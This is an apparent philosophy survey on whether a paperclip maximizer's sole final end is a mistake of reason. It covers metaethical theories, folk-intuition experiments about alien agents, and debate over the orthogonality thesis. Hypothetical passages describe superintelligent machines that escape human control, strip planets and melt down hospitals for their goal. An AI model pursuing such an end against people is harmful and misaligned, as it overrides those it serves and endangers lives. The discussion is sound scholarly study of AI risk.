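If we add pain to the example, the machine loses this advantage. A maximizer that could suffer would accept ten years of agony for one more paperclip, and Parfit would have to say that this choice is as irrational for a machine as for a person.

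### Reasoning well for a human being

Foot later gave up the view that morality gives reasons only to people with the right desires. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she argued that we evaluate human choices much as we evaluate an oak's roots. An oak needs deep, sturdy roots, so one with shallow roots is defective. Wolves hunt in packs, so there is something wrong with a wolf that eats its share but doesn't join the hunt.

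She drew on Michael Thompson's account of how we describe living things. A naturalist who says that the mayfly breeds shortly before dying is describing how mayflies live, not giving a statistic, since most mayflies die before they can breed. The description provides a standard that a particular mayfly can fail to meet. Thompson calls what the naturalist is describing a life-form.

Human beings need to rely on one another, because we couldn't live as we do if nobody kept promises or looked after children. Foot concluded that a person who sees no reason to keep a promise, or to help someone in pain, reasons badly for a human being, however consistent he is, and Caligula is defective in this way.

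The grass-counter is harmless, but Foot would probably find something wrong with him too. She recalled hearing a doctor describe a patient, perhaps after a brain operation, as perfectly happy picking up leaves all day. She thought even the kindest father wouldn't arrange such an operation for his normal child, because contentment with so little isn't what we mean by a good human life.

The paperclip maximizer has no life-form, so this standard doesn't apply to it. We can still call it a good or bad machine, as we call a toaster good if it browns bread evenly. But Foot regards this sort of goodness as secondary, because it depends on what people want the thing for. If the engineers wanted some paperclips and also wanted to stay alive, the maximizer is a very bad machine, but that doesn't mean it has reasoned badly.

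Suppose the maximizer repairs itself, builds copies and has been spreading through space for a million years. Someone might then say that it has a life-form after all, and that it lives by landing on planets, stripping them of metal and sending out copies. A maximizer that stopped to spare a hospital might then be defective, like the wolf that doesn't join the hunt. So either Foot has no standard for the machine or the machine meets its own. In both cases she can call the human eccentric irrational without saying the same of the maximizer, so she has to reject the parity premise.

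The philosopher John McDowell raised a difficulty for views like hers by imagining a wolf that acquires reason. The wolf can agree that wolves need to hunt together and still ask why it should join in. It isn't obvious that a fact about wolves would answer that question. A human grass-counter could likewise agree that he is a poor specimen of a human being and ask why he should care.

Smith makes a similar point about being good of a kind. A good next move for a burglar might be to lie to the security guard, but it doesn't follow that the burglar has any reason to want to lie. If these objections succeed, Foot can no longer say that the human eccentric makes a mistake of reason, and she loses the difference she finds between him and the machine.

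### Norms that come with being an agent

Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) starts from our ability to step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. She thinks we answer by seeing ourselves in some role, perhaps as a mother or a carpenter, that makes certain things worth doing. She argues that we couldn't value any of these roles without valuing our humanity, meaning our capacity to choose ends through reflection. She also thinks reasons are essentially shareable, so we can't value this capacity in ourselves and disregard it in others.

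Korsgaard denies that Caligula could be fully coherent, because he depends on a capacity in himself that he treats as worthless in his victims. The grass-counter can escape criticism because he can think of himself as someone who counts grass and still respect other people. That respect would require him to stop counting if he had to step over an injured child to reach the next lawn.

Whether the maximizer makes Caligula's mistake depends on whether it reflects as we do. If it can question its drive to make paperclips and decides to act on it, Korsgaard's argument applies to it as it does to Caligula. If it can't question that drive, it is more like a spider. Korsgaard thinks a spider acts when it spins a web, but its instincts determine what it does and it can't question them. Nobody calls the spider irrational for trapping flies. Since we have assumed that the maximizer is as reflective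 as the human eccentrics, Korsgaard should judge it as she judges Caligula.

Smith, a subjectivist who hopes for convergence, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. He thinks that being fully rational itself requires certain desires, so everyone has some of the same reasons whatever they happen to want. His argument goes like this:

1. A rational agent can form beliefs in response to reasons, and can act so as to realize its desires.
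2. These two capacities can conflict. In wishful thinking, for example, a desire leads someone to believe what the evidence doesn't support.
3. A fully rational agent has both capacities to the greatest degree, exercises them fully and has a psychology in which they fit together.
4. They can fit together only if the agent has certain dominant final desires. It must want not to interfere with its own use of these capacities, now or later, or with anyone else's. It must also want to do what it can to ensure that it and others have such capacities.
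5. So every fully rational agent has these desires.

A paperclip maximizer could face this conflict if a billionaire offered it ten million paperclips to take a pill that would make it believe the earth is flat. The false belief would lose it only a few thousand paperclips through misdirected shipping. A machine that wanted only paperclips would take the pill, whereas Smith's ideal agent would refuse it. The machine would get what it wants but damage its ability to believe what the evidence supports.

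If he is right, a perfectly coherent agent can't have paperclips as its only final end. The maximizer's ideal counterpart would also want people to be able to think and act, and would have to leave them and their hospitals alone. The grass-counter would need to acquire the same desires, but he could still go on counting.

This argument also applies to a maximizer that feels no pain. Smith derives the desire to avoid agony from the desire to protect the two capacities, because nobody in agony can think or act properly. Such a machine has the same reason to avoid a power cut. It also has a reason not to put people in agony, since that would stop them from using their own capacities.

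A defender of the maximizer can question step 4. The machine could settle every conflict in favour of paperclips. When it decides to take the pill, its beliefs may all be true and its intentions may fit together, in which case it passes the ordinary test of structural rationality. Smith has to show that a rational agent needs more coherence than that.

It is also unclear why other people's capacities are relevant to the argument. The machine could take perfect care of its own reasoning while dismantling everyone else's brain, and its two capacities would not conflict. Smith only sketches this step of the argument, although it is the one that matters most to the people the machine would harm.

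In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), David Enoch objected to any attempt to derive reasons from what it is to be an agent. Suppose nobody counts as an agent without a certain aim. Someone could answer that he is happy to be a shmagent, someone very like an agent but without that aim. Similarly, you may not count as playing chess unless you are trying to checkmate your opponent. That gives you no reason to try unless you have a reason to play chess rather than some other game with the same pieces.

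A common reply is that we can stop playing chess but can't stop being agents. Even asking whether to be an agent involves deliberating, which is something agents do. Enoch doubts that this helps, because if you were unable to leave a chess game, you could still wonder whether you had any reason to win it.

The reply is even weaker for machines. People are agents whether they like it or not, but engineers might be able to build a shmagent. It could lack the aim that Korsgaard or Smith thinks essential to agency and still learn, plan and negotiate as the paperclip maximizer does. It could make paperclips without needing to ask why it should be an agent. Korsgaard and Smith could refuse to call it an agent, but that wouldn't show that it was making a mistake.

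### Were we just lucky?

Objectivists also have to explain how they know which ends are worth having. Sharon Street argues that those who hold a view like Parfit's can't. As Chappell (2012) reconstructs her argument in *Knowing What Matters*, there are many coherent sets of values, including some on which pain is good. We have ours because of natural causes such as evolution and upbringing. Parfit accepts that facts about what matters don't cause anything, so they can't have guided this process. It would then be a striking coincidence if we had ended up with the right values.

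Street compares the objectivist to someone who insists that she has won the New York Lottery when her only evidence is that she entered it. Street thinks that if there were objective normative truths, we would probably be wrong about them, as would the coherent Caligula, the grass-counter and the hand-clasper.

Suppose engineers build 1,000 machines and randomly give each a different final goal. Only one of these goals is worth having, but each machine starts out 95% confident that its own goal is the worthwhile one, so 999 of them are wrong. If evolution shaped our values just as independently of what matters, it may seem that we should be much less confident in them than we are.

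Chappell answers that Street has no right to assume equal odds. We give every lottery ticket the same chance because we know how the draw works, but no draw decided whether pain is bad. He thinks it overwhelmingly more likely that pain is bad than that it is good, and he finds nothing in Street's argument that should change his mind.

Chappell also distinguishes being lucky in your answers from being lucky to have become someone who can work them out. Suppose a girl wins a school place by lottery and learns long division from an excellent teacher. She was lucky to get in, but she gets her sums right because she knows how to do them. He suggests that some psychologies are fitting, meaning that they respond to reasons as they should. If natural causes happened to give us such a psychology, that luck is no reason to doubt our conclusions. On this view, the one machine with a worthwhile end could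 be right to be confident if it understood why its end was worth having, and the errors of the other 999 would give it no reason to change its mind.

Chappell admits that this reasoning is circular, because he relies on his values to judge that his values are reliable. He thinks we can't avoid this. A person might take the sun's rising every morning as evidence that it won't rise tomorrow. We couldn't refute him without relying on our own way of learning from experience, but we would still expect the sun to rise.

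Chappell's reply seems to show that an objectivist can keep her confidence without contradicting herself, but it gives her no argument that would persuade a maximizer. If the machine believed that paperclips were worth making, it could give the same reply about paperclips, and be just as glad of the training that, in its view, taught it their value. Chappell accepts that a mistaken view can have the same structure as the right one, but he thinks it is still wrong about what matters.

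Chappell also tries to turn the argument against Street. On her view, if a maximizer's judgment that it ought to melt down a hospital survives scrutiny from its own standpoint, then it ought to do so. But many of us judge that we ought not to melt down a hospital even if we were maximizers. If our judgment survives scrutiny too, Street's theory implies that both judgments are true, which they can't be. She therefore has to show that the objectivist's judgment could never survive scrutiny from anyone's standpoint, and Chappell reports that she agrees that she has to show this.

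Parfit and Chappell disagree about whether it would matter if someone built a paperclip maximizer. Parfit worried that if many others disagreed with us even under ideal conditions, we could hardly claim a special ability to recognize what matters. He hoped to show that there would be no such deep disagreement. A fully informed machine that sincerely believed that paperclips matter would be weak evidence against him, and a large number of them would be stronger evidence.

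Chappell thinks it would make no difference whether the machine actually existed. If your thermometer and mine give different readings, one of them is probably faulty, and we couldn't learn that from an imaginary thermometer. But if the machine has reasoned without error from different assumptions, we learn nothing from its existence that we couldn't have learned by imagining it. And if it only wants paperclips, without believing that they are worth wanting, it doesn't disagree with us about what matters.

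### The verdicts compared

The table assumes that the maximizer is consistent, fully informed and unable to feel pain.

| Theory | What is wrong with the human eccentric | Verdict on the paperclip maximizer | Same standard for both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit | He wants what he has strong reason not to want, or ignores good reasons to want other things | Open to criticism for its trivial end, and irrational if a stranger's agony gives every agent a strong reason | Yes |
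| Scanlon | He fails to respond to reasons, but is irrational only if he goes against his own judgment | The same if it can make judgments about reasons, and otherwise non-rational | Yes |
| Foot in 1972 | He neglects his own interests, if he does | No mistake, because it has no interests to neglect | Yes |
| Foot's later view, with Thompson | He reasons badly for a human being | No standard applies, or it meets the standard of its own kind | No |
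| Korsgaard | He disregards in others a capacity he must value in himself, though a considerate grass-counter does not | The same mistake as Caligula's if it can question its drive, and otherwise no mistake | Yes, for agents that reflect |
| Smith | He lacks desires that every fully coherent agent would have | It lacks the same desires, so it is not fully rational | Yes |

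## Do intuitions against eccentrics weaken when the agent is not human?

Parfit describes the man who ignores future Tuesdays and expects readers to agree that he is irrational, without proving it. The case against the other eccentrics depends on the same kind of reaction, which may be weaker when the agent isn't human. Suppose a reader feels sure that a man who lived only to make paperclips would be making a mistake, but doesn't feel this about a machine that did the same. On a few objectivist theories, such as Foot's later view, both reactions would be right. Unless she accepts one of those theories, she has to work out which reaction to trust.

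### Does Parfit's man still seem irrational in detail?

Sharon Street discussed Parfit's example in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). In a reply published the same year, "Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", Chappell reports her as arguing that the man in the example is not so obviously irrational once we imagine him in vivid detail.

Parfit's description fits more than one man, and the differences matter. One such man is indifferent to Tuesday's pain only until Tuesday begins. On Monday he books an agonizing operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he desperately wants to cancel it. Street pointed out that his earlier and later selves would be in conflict, with Monday's self plotting to make sure the operation goes ahead and Tuesday's self trying to escape. Chappell agrees that this complicates the example. It is almost as if a different agent took over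 the body every Tuesday, so we may be objecting to one person's cruelty to another.

To avoid this, we can suppose that the man is just as indifferent on Tuesday itself. Street describes such a man, Indy. Perhaps because of some strange evolutionary history, he feels detached from pain every Tuesday, as a Buddhist monk might from the heat of burning coals. He lies calmly through the operation and has no regrets on Wednesday. It is hard to see what he has done wrong.

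One explanation for the change is that we fill the gaps in a short description with details from an ordinary person. An ordinary man who had booked that operation would be in agony on Tuesday and regret his choice on Wednesday. We may be reacting to that regret, which a coherent eccentric wouldn't feel. Our reaction to Rawls's grass-counter could have the same problem if we picture him at sixty, wishing he had married.

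Chappell thinks Street has made Indy look reasonable by changing the example. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one day that pain had stopped bothering him and work out that it must be Tuesday. His detachment doesn't depend on his beliefs about the date. Like most people, he seems to want to avoid pain that bothers him.

The man Chappell has in mind feels pain the same way every day and cares about Tuesday as such. If someone tricked him into thinking a Tuesday was a Wednesday, he would find his pain as agonizing as ever. Chappell tests Indy by offering him a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. In the first, the machine waits until Tuesday, convinces him that it is Wednesday, and makes him suffer intensely. In the second, it makes him suffer moderately on Wednesday. If Indy chooses the second, he was never really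 indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the first, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit said.

One commenter on the post had doubted Parfit's verdict because they had been picturing the detached man. The commenter thought the verdict did seem to hold for Chappell's man, but admitted to still filling in details that the story left open.

Adding detail can correct a mistaken impression of an eccentric, but it can also replace that eccentric with a different one. Both can happen with the paperclip maximizer. If we imagine it thrilled by every new paperclip, we add a pleasure that isn't part of the example. Picturing it as a faulty factory robot that repeats the same movement leaves out its ability to reason.

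### Minds we are used to

Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that human minds form a small, tight cluster among all possible minds. He thinks the personalities of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different only because we are used to comparing people with other people. If their brains lay side by side, we might not be able to tell whose was whose.

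This may help explain why the grass-counter seems so odd. He is unusual for a human being, and we rarely have to think about agents less like us than he is. But being unusual doesn't make him irrational. If our sense of what is reasonable comes from dealing with people, we should also be wary of it when it leads us to excuse a machine.

*Humans in Funny Suits* gives another reason for caution. We usually understand other people by putting ourselves in their place, which the essay calls "empathic inference". This doesn't work for a mind that has emotions we have never felt, or lacks emotions we would feel. An alien watching the Marx Brothers might have no idea why anyone would want to watch them. If we can't put ourselves in a paperclip maximizer's place, we may have no intuition about it at all, and we can easily mistake that for a judgment that it has done nothing wrong.

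### The beings who wanted pentagons

Several experiments have tested how people judge minds very different from their own. Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011), in *Folk Moral Relativism*, invented an alien species, the Pentars, who have no interest in friendship or love. Their main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe, which makes them similar to the paperclip maximizer.

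In one study, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about a man who kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive, and another who tests a new knife by stabbing a random passerby. In each case, a classmate of the student thought the act was wrong and someone else thought it was permissible. This second judge was an ordinary student called Sam for some students, a member of an isolated tribe of Amazonian warriors called the Mamilons for others, and a Pentar for the rest.

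The students then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong. Their average rating was 5.4 when the other judge was Sam, 4.4 when it was the Mamilon and 3.2 when it was the Pentar. So on average they leaned towards saying the classmate and the Pentar could both be right, though individual answers varied widely.

The same pattern appeared, more weakly, among 151 students in Singapore. In another study, 61 students in Charleston judged all three cases and still rated them differently, with averages of 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7. People often drop such a difference when they see the cases side by side and recognize it as a bias, so these students seem to have thought it was right to judge the Pentar differently.

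Florian Cova and colleagues later repeated the research as part of the project *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (2018). FORRT's *Folk Moral Relativism*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their attempt as successful, with an effect in the same direction as the original.

Sarkissian and colleagues also found that people can refuse to call someone's moral belief incorrect and still think the person has no good reason for it, so this refusal does not show that people excuse agents with alien ends. They gave 90 students at Duke University cases involving a classmate and a Mamilon. In one, a man robs the Red Cross, his employer, to pay for a second holiday. In another, a woman promises to take a friend's sick child to hospital for surgery and goes shopping instead.

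One group of students gave an average rating of 2.9 to the claim that at least one of the judges' beliefs must be incorrect. Another group gave an average of 4.4 to the claim that at least one of the judges must lack a good reason for their belief. The pattern reversed for factual disputes, such as whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew in by helicopter, with averages of 4.7 for an incorrect belief and 3.0 for lack of a good reason.

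This question is closer to one about rationality, and people were less lenient in answering it. But the researchers asked it only about the human tribe, so the students who thought a Pentar might be right about the stabbing could also have thought it had no good reason for its opinion.

### Did the alien know what it was judging?

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, suspected that many people had imagined the Pentar misunderstanding the crime. The Pentar might have thought, for instance, that the passerby had agreed to be stabbed. The two judges would then be judging different acts, and both could be right.

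They first repeated the experiment with about 600 American adults and found a similar fall, from 5.8 for an American student to 4.9 for a Mamilon and 4.3 for a Pentar. They then asked participants what they had assumed. On the same kind of scale, average agreement that the agent understood that the victim didn't want to be hurt fell from 5.7 for the American student to 4.5 for the Mamilon and 3.4 for the Pentar. Participants also leaned slightly towards saying they had assumed the Pentar thought the purpose of the killing was to make pentagons.

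These assumptions explain only part of the effect. People who thought the second judge understood the victim's wishes were more likely to say that one of the judges must be wrong. After the researchers adjusted for this and for assumptions about whether the judge knew that Americans consider such acts wrong, a Pentar still lowered agreement by 1.1 points, compared with 1.5 points before the adjustment. People may have made other assumptions that the researchers didn't include, or they may really have thought that the Pentar could be right.

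In their next study, the researchers specified that the child was healthy, that the stabbing victim was innocent and unwilling, and that the second judge knew Americans thought the act was wrong. People could now answer that only the American who condemned the act was correct, that both judges were correct, or that there was no truth of the matter. Nearly everyone agreed that the act was unjust.

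A further study used only the stabbing and always had an alien as the second judge. The researchers varied whether the alien could feel things like love and pain, and whether it understood that pain is why people don't want to be stabbed. The table gives the results of both studies.

| Second judge | Only the American who condemned the act is correct | Both are correct | No truth of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
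| Another American | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Mamilon | 74% | 15% | 11% |
| Alien that feels no love or pain | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| *Stabbing only:* | | | |
| Alien that feels and understands | 74% | 6% | 19% |
| Alien that understands but doesn't feel | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Alien that neither feels nor understands | 48% | 34% | 18% |

Understanding seems to matter much more than feeling. When the unfeeling alien understood why people don't want to be stabbed, 70% said that only the American was correct, compared with 48% when it didn't. When the alien also had feelings, the figure was 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

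Only the aliens that understood said that the stabbing was not wrong "even if it causes the innocent person undesirable pain", so some people may have reacted to the callousness of that remark. Feeling may also have made a difference, because far more people said that both judges were correct when the alien understood without feeling than when it did both. The second study had no human judge for comparison, so it can't show that understanding removes the whole difference between people and aliens.

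Sousa and colleagues also left the pentagons out of both studies. They described what the aliens could feel or understand, but gave them no unusual goal. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether people are more lenient towards an agent because it has a strange final end.

Two more studies, with human agents only, suggest that people are least lenient when an act seems unjust to them. A Mamilon called Baako did something that his tribe accepts, and an outsider said that it was wrong regardless of cultural norms. In the second of these, 92% sided with the outsider when Baako killed a healthy child for being unattractive, but only 37% did when the child was dying in pain from a contagious disease. When he stabbed a man, 81% sided with the outsider if he did it to show his power, and 43% if it was part of a rite of passage. How unjust people thought the act was predicted their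 answers better than how much pain they thought it caused.

If injustice is what makes people's intuitions firm, they may not be firm about harmless eccentrics. For example, someone could confidently condemn a maximizer that melts down a hospital but have no strong opinion about a machine that counts grains of sand.

### What do people expect of a clever machine?

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies with nearly 4,000 people. In one, British adults read about either a man called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI. Each had very low intelligence until a breakthrough made it superhumanly intelligent. Participants rated how moral the character was before and after the change, on a scale from 1 to 7. Tom's rating rose by about 0.2 points and OmegaAI's by about 1.1.

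People might have thought only that a cleverer machine would know more about morality, so Myers and Everett told another group that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals. They asked separately about moral knowledge and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. People expected knowledge to increase more, but they also expected motivation to increase, by 0.84 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. In the final study, people directly estimated how much the change would affect each trait. They again expected more moral motivation, but equally for the man and the machine.

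In the final study, participants also expected the extra intelligence to make both Tom and OmegaAI more dangerous, so they weren't simply naive about clever machines. Myers and Everett note that more capable AI systems in current use tend to match human moral judgments better, largely because developers put a lot of work into training them to. Participants may have been generalizing from such systems. Nobody told them what OmegaAI's final end was, and it would have been natural to imagine a helpful assistant.

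This could distort people's judgments in thought experiments about the paperclip maximizer. If people expect a highly intelligent machine to care about others, they may find it hard to imagine one that doesn't, and so judge a different machine from the one described. Some may picture a machine that is good at making paperclips but stupid about everything else, and excuse it as they would a child. Others may call it irrational because they doubt that it is really so intelligent.

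Another result bears more directly on whether people hold humans to a higher standard. When Tom and OmegaAI were both very low in morality, people rated Tom as less intelligent than OmegaAI. When both were very high in morality, people rated the two as equally intelligent. People seem to count wickedness against a man's intelligence more than against a machine's. However, the researchers defined morality partly as the ability to make good decisions and know what is right. People may have thought that a man who lacked this ability must be unusually dim, but not have expected a machine to have it.

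### Asking about the end itself

Participants in these experiments judged who is right about a murder, or how moral a clever machine would be, not whether having a particular final end is a mistake of reason. The two questions can have different answers. Sousa and colleagues repeated the pentagon experiment with a description of the Pentars as "extraordinarily rational and efficient" in pursuing their goal, so a reader could accept that the Pentars were rational and still think they were wrong about murder.

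According to a comment on exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, Street asks readers to set aside their intuitions about strictly moral reasons when they consider the coherent Caligula. She does so because moral reasons may differ from the reasons a person has overall.

An experiment could test this question with a harmless end, so that injustice doesn't affect the answers. People would read about an agent whose only final end is to count the blades of grass on an uninhabited island. The agent would be a man for some readers, an alien for others and a machine for the rest. In every version it would know all the relevant facts, have no conflicting attitudes and still want to count grass after long reflection. It wouldn't enjoy the counting, since readers might otherwise think the man was counting for pleasure. Half of the readers in each group would also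 be told that the agent understands exactly what friendship and music mean to those who love them.

Everyone would then answer several questions on separate scales:

- Is the agent making a mistake in wanting this for its own sake?
- Does it have any good reason to count the grass?
- Is it doing anything morally wrong?
- Is it good at working out how to get what it wants?
- Do you feel sorry for it?

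The last question tests whether readers who call the man irrational really just pity him. It would also help to include a man who wants to count grass but knowingly moves to a desert where none grows. If readers found no more fault with his reasoning than with the successful counter's, they would probably be answering a different question from the one the researchers intended.

The experiment would be fairly easy to run. Answers to questions like these often have a standard deviation of about 2 points. Researchers would then need about 251 people in each group (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2² ÷ 0.5²) to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between two groups, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The six main groups would total about 1,500 people, well under half the number that Myers and Everett recruited.

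If readers excused the machine only when nobody had told them that it understood friendship and music, they were probably lenient because they assumed it didn't. If they knew that it understood and still excused it while blaming the man, they would be treating some other difference between the two agents as relevant. The experiment couldn't settle whether they were right to do so.

### What could a weaker intuition show?

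Suppose someone's intuition that the man is irrational does weaken when she considers the machine instead. She might conclude that she had mistaken his being very unlike the people she knew for a mistake of reason, and that her intuition weakened because the machine isn't supposed to be like them.

Or she might conclude that she had failed to imagine the machine as a reasoner. We don't call a crocodile irrational for eating a swimmer. The commenter on exapologist's post mentions aliens that hunt people for sport, and wonders whether they might be like smarter crocodiles, and so not moral agents at all. If she thinks of the maximizer this way, she hasn't judged its end reasonable, only stopped expecting it to have reasons.

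The experiments give some support to this second explanation. People became much firmer in their views when they learned that an alien who disagreed with them understood why nobody wants to be stabbed. But this was about a moral judgment, and the alien had no strange goal. The Charleston students' judgments fit either explanation, because seeing Sam and a Pentar side by side wouldn't help anyone who couldn't imagine how a Pentar thinks.

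Both explanations can also be true of the same person. She may judge the man too harshly because she imagines regrets he doesn't have, and the machine too leniently because she imagines it as less thoughtful than it is. She could correct for this by picturing a grass-counter who dies at ninety without ever having wished for another life, and a machine that understands friendship, can predict exactly how much grief it will cause, and has considered whether that is a reason to stop. Many people's reactions to the two would probably then become more similar.

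The intuition that eccentrics are irrational might weaken when the agent is not human, even if the agent is making the same mistake. We usually call people irrational when we hope to change their minds, or at least to warn others against copying them. A friend might tell a man who counts blades of grass that he is being irrational to get him to come to dinner, but there would be little point in saying so to a nonhuman agent such as a Pentar. That could make us quicker to call people irrational.

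The intuition that an eccentric is irrational may also weaken less for some non-human eccentrics than for others. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* says that Parfit's man who ignores future Tuesdays would, if he were fully rational, recognize that the day of the week doesn't matter to how bad a pain is. It then draws a parallel with a machine millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann. Its objection to the man doesn't refer to his being human. Suppose an alien suffers just as we do, but doesn't care about agony on every seventh day of its planet's calendar. Readers who think the man is irrational would probably think the same of the alien. They may feel much less sure about an alien that spends its life counting pebbles, because they don't know what else it could have done with its time.

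## If the paperclip maximizer is irrational, would intelligence change its end?

On several objectivist theories, wanting only paperclips is a mistake of reason. If so, we might expect a machine intelligent enough to take the planet apart for its metal to notice the mistake and correct it, as it would correct an arithmetic error. But if the orthogonality thesis is true, we can't count on this, because more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final end.

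Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays could be very intelligent in this sense. He might compare surgeons carefully, predict accurately how long his operation will take, and book it for a Tuesday. Bostrom doesn't say whether this man is irrational. His argument requires only that the man isn't necessarily unintelligent. Bostrom chose this notion, which is narrower than rationality, because he wanted to predict what machines would do, and a machine could be very powerful without meeting a philosopher's standard of rationality.

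### How the thesis could survive

Hume thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every truth about what is worth doing and do nothing about it. This would support Bostrom's view, but he doesn't rely on it. Even if Hume was wrong, and believing that agony is bad gives an agent some motivation to prevent it, the machine's desire for paperclips might be stronger, just as a man may sincerely believe that he should stay sober and drink anyway. Or the machine might become extremely intelligent without ever forming that belief. Engineers might even build something so alien that it has nothing we would recognize as beliefs or desires but still steers the world towards more paperclips.

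Bostrom makes a similar point about objective moral facts. Even if fully understanding these facts would compel anyone to act on them, the machine might be excellent at planning yet lack some faculty that full understanding requires.

These replies protect the thesis from almost any theory of ethics, but only because the thesis is so modest. Bostrom says that such a machine is logically possible, not that it would be easy to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes the slide from this claim to the much stronger one that hostile machines are likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis in a form closer to what engineers need to know: training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final end, such as human welfare.

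Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if we take it literally. A machine that wanted above all to be less efficient wouldn't stay intelligent for long. He sets aside ends like this one, and ends so complicated that describing them would take five planets' worth of material. For any other end, someone who denies the thesis would have to claim that a human society with a million years and huge resources could never design an efficient machine with that end, and that a society strongly motivated to achieve the end itself would fail.

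The second demand seems unfair. If Yudkowsky's aliens paid us a fortune for every paperclip, we would make many, but we would want them for the money. Someone can accept this and still doubt that a very intelligent agent would keep wanting paperclips for their own sake.

### Could a dangerous machine question its end?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that warnings about superintelligence depend on two different notions of intelligence. People expect a superintelligent machine to escape human control because they imagine it has general intelligence like ours, only more of it. But when they say it could have any end, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If "intelligence" changes meaning between these two claims, the argument is invalid.

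Their main example is a machine that plays a board game. A chess program can beat any human without endangering anyone, because it represents nothing except the board. In the frightening stories, a chess machine realizes that it would win more often if it had more electricity, or if its opponents were dead. To realize this, it has to consider what affects its chances beyond the board. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that can do that couldn't also consider whether winning is worth it. They say a person brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on that end and revise it.

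Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that being able to consider a thought is different from coming to accept it. A superintelligent machine that wants only to win at the board game Go can consider the thought that some things are more important than winning. It can also consider the thought that the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence will lead it to reject that thought. If "more important" means more important to the machine, then the first thought is false too. Müller and Cannon need "more important" to mean something that doesn't depend on what the machine wants.

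Like Yudkowsky, Häggström thinks that a paperclip maximizer would judge any new end, such as preserving ecosystems, by how many paperclips adopting it would produce, and so would usually keep its old one. Dung also accepts that a superintelligent machine could probably reconsider its end, but says that this ability doesn't give it a motive to change it.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and apply a more fundamental standard. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final end. It would have wanted to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes a machine can have a stable final end of this kind, which is part of what his opponents doubt.

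The circularity matters for predicting what engineers will build, but it matters less for the paperclip maximizer as we have defined it, which has one final end and keeps it on reflection. Müller and Cannon's sand-counter probably wants other things too, such as company, and can judge counting by those. The maximizer and Rawls's grass-counter have no other ends by which to judge their own.

### Does learning about the world teach right from wrong?

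*Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) suggests that the ability to respond to evidence and the ability to respond to things like harm may have a common root. If so, engineers couldn't easily remove the second without damaging the first. Railton points out that psychopaths, though reputed to be brilliant planners, tend to have serious problems with attention and impulse control, and are bad at foreseeing harm even to themselves. Infants also learn about objects and other people's minds at the same time, and each kind of learning helps the other.

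Railton accepts that manipulative people can do well by exploiting everyone else's trust, but he doubts that a community of them could learn as much as a community of people who cooperate. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which would learn to drive safely much sooner if they shared their data than if each kept it for its own advantage.

A paperclip maximizer could get most of these benefits from copies of itself. Because they would all want paperclips, a thousand maximizers could share everything they learned without caring about anyone else. The evidence about psychopaths comes from human brains, in which the same developmental problem might damage both abilities. As Dung notes, Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. If Railton is right, amoral ones would be less likely.

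*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis because intelligence evolved in creatures with needs, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Perhaps every intelligent agent needs some values to decide what is worth learning, but a maximizer that values paperclips would have reason to learn about steel, and it could go on to study most of physics, economics and human psychology for the same reason.

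The essay that likened Parfit's man to a machine far smarter than von Neumann also argues that a machine that took over the world would have to know calculus. It reasons that if the machine can grasp mathematical truths, which nobody can see or touch, it should be able to grasp truths about what is worth wanting. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly argues that AI has a decent chance of sharing our moral values if moral truths are real in the way that mathematical truths are.

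A paperclip maximizer has a use for mathematics. If it gets a calculation wrong, a bridge carrying its steel may collapse, leaving it with fewer paperclips. But if it wrongly believes that agony doesn't matter, it loses no paperclips, provided it can still predict what people in agony will do. It might still discover that agony matters, but making paperclips wouldn't correct the error. *Against Coercion* also points out that we can break moral laws but not physical ones, so knowing the truth might not change the maximizer's end.

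Current AI systems already seem to know a good deal about morality. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes asking a language model whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model said no and gave the right moral reasons. This makes it less likely that a superintelligent machine would kill people because it had misunderstood its instructions. But the paperclip maximizer understands its instructions and knows that people don't want it to melt down their hospitals.

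### Learning what one's end is

Petersen thinks a machine might become ethical by working out what its own end is. Engineers can't write a complex end into a machine in full detail, so the machine has to learn it, but it is hard to see how anyone could learn a final end. If the machine corrects its end by some further standard, meeting that standard was its real end all along, and if it has no such standard, the change is arbitrary.

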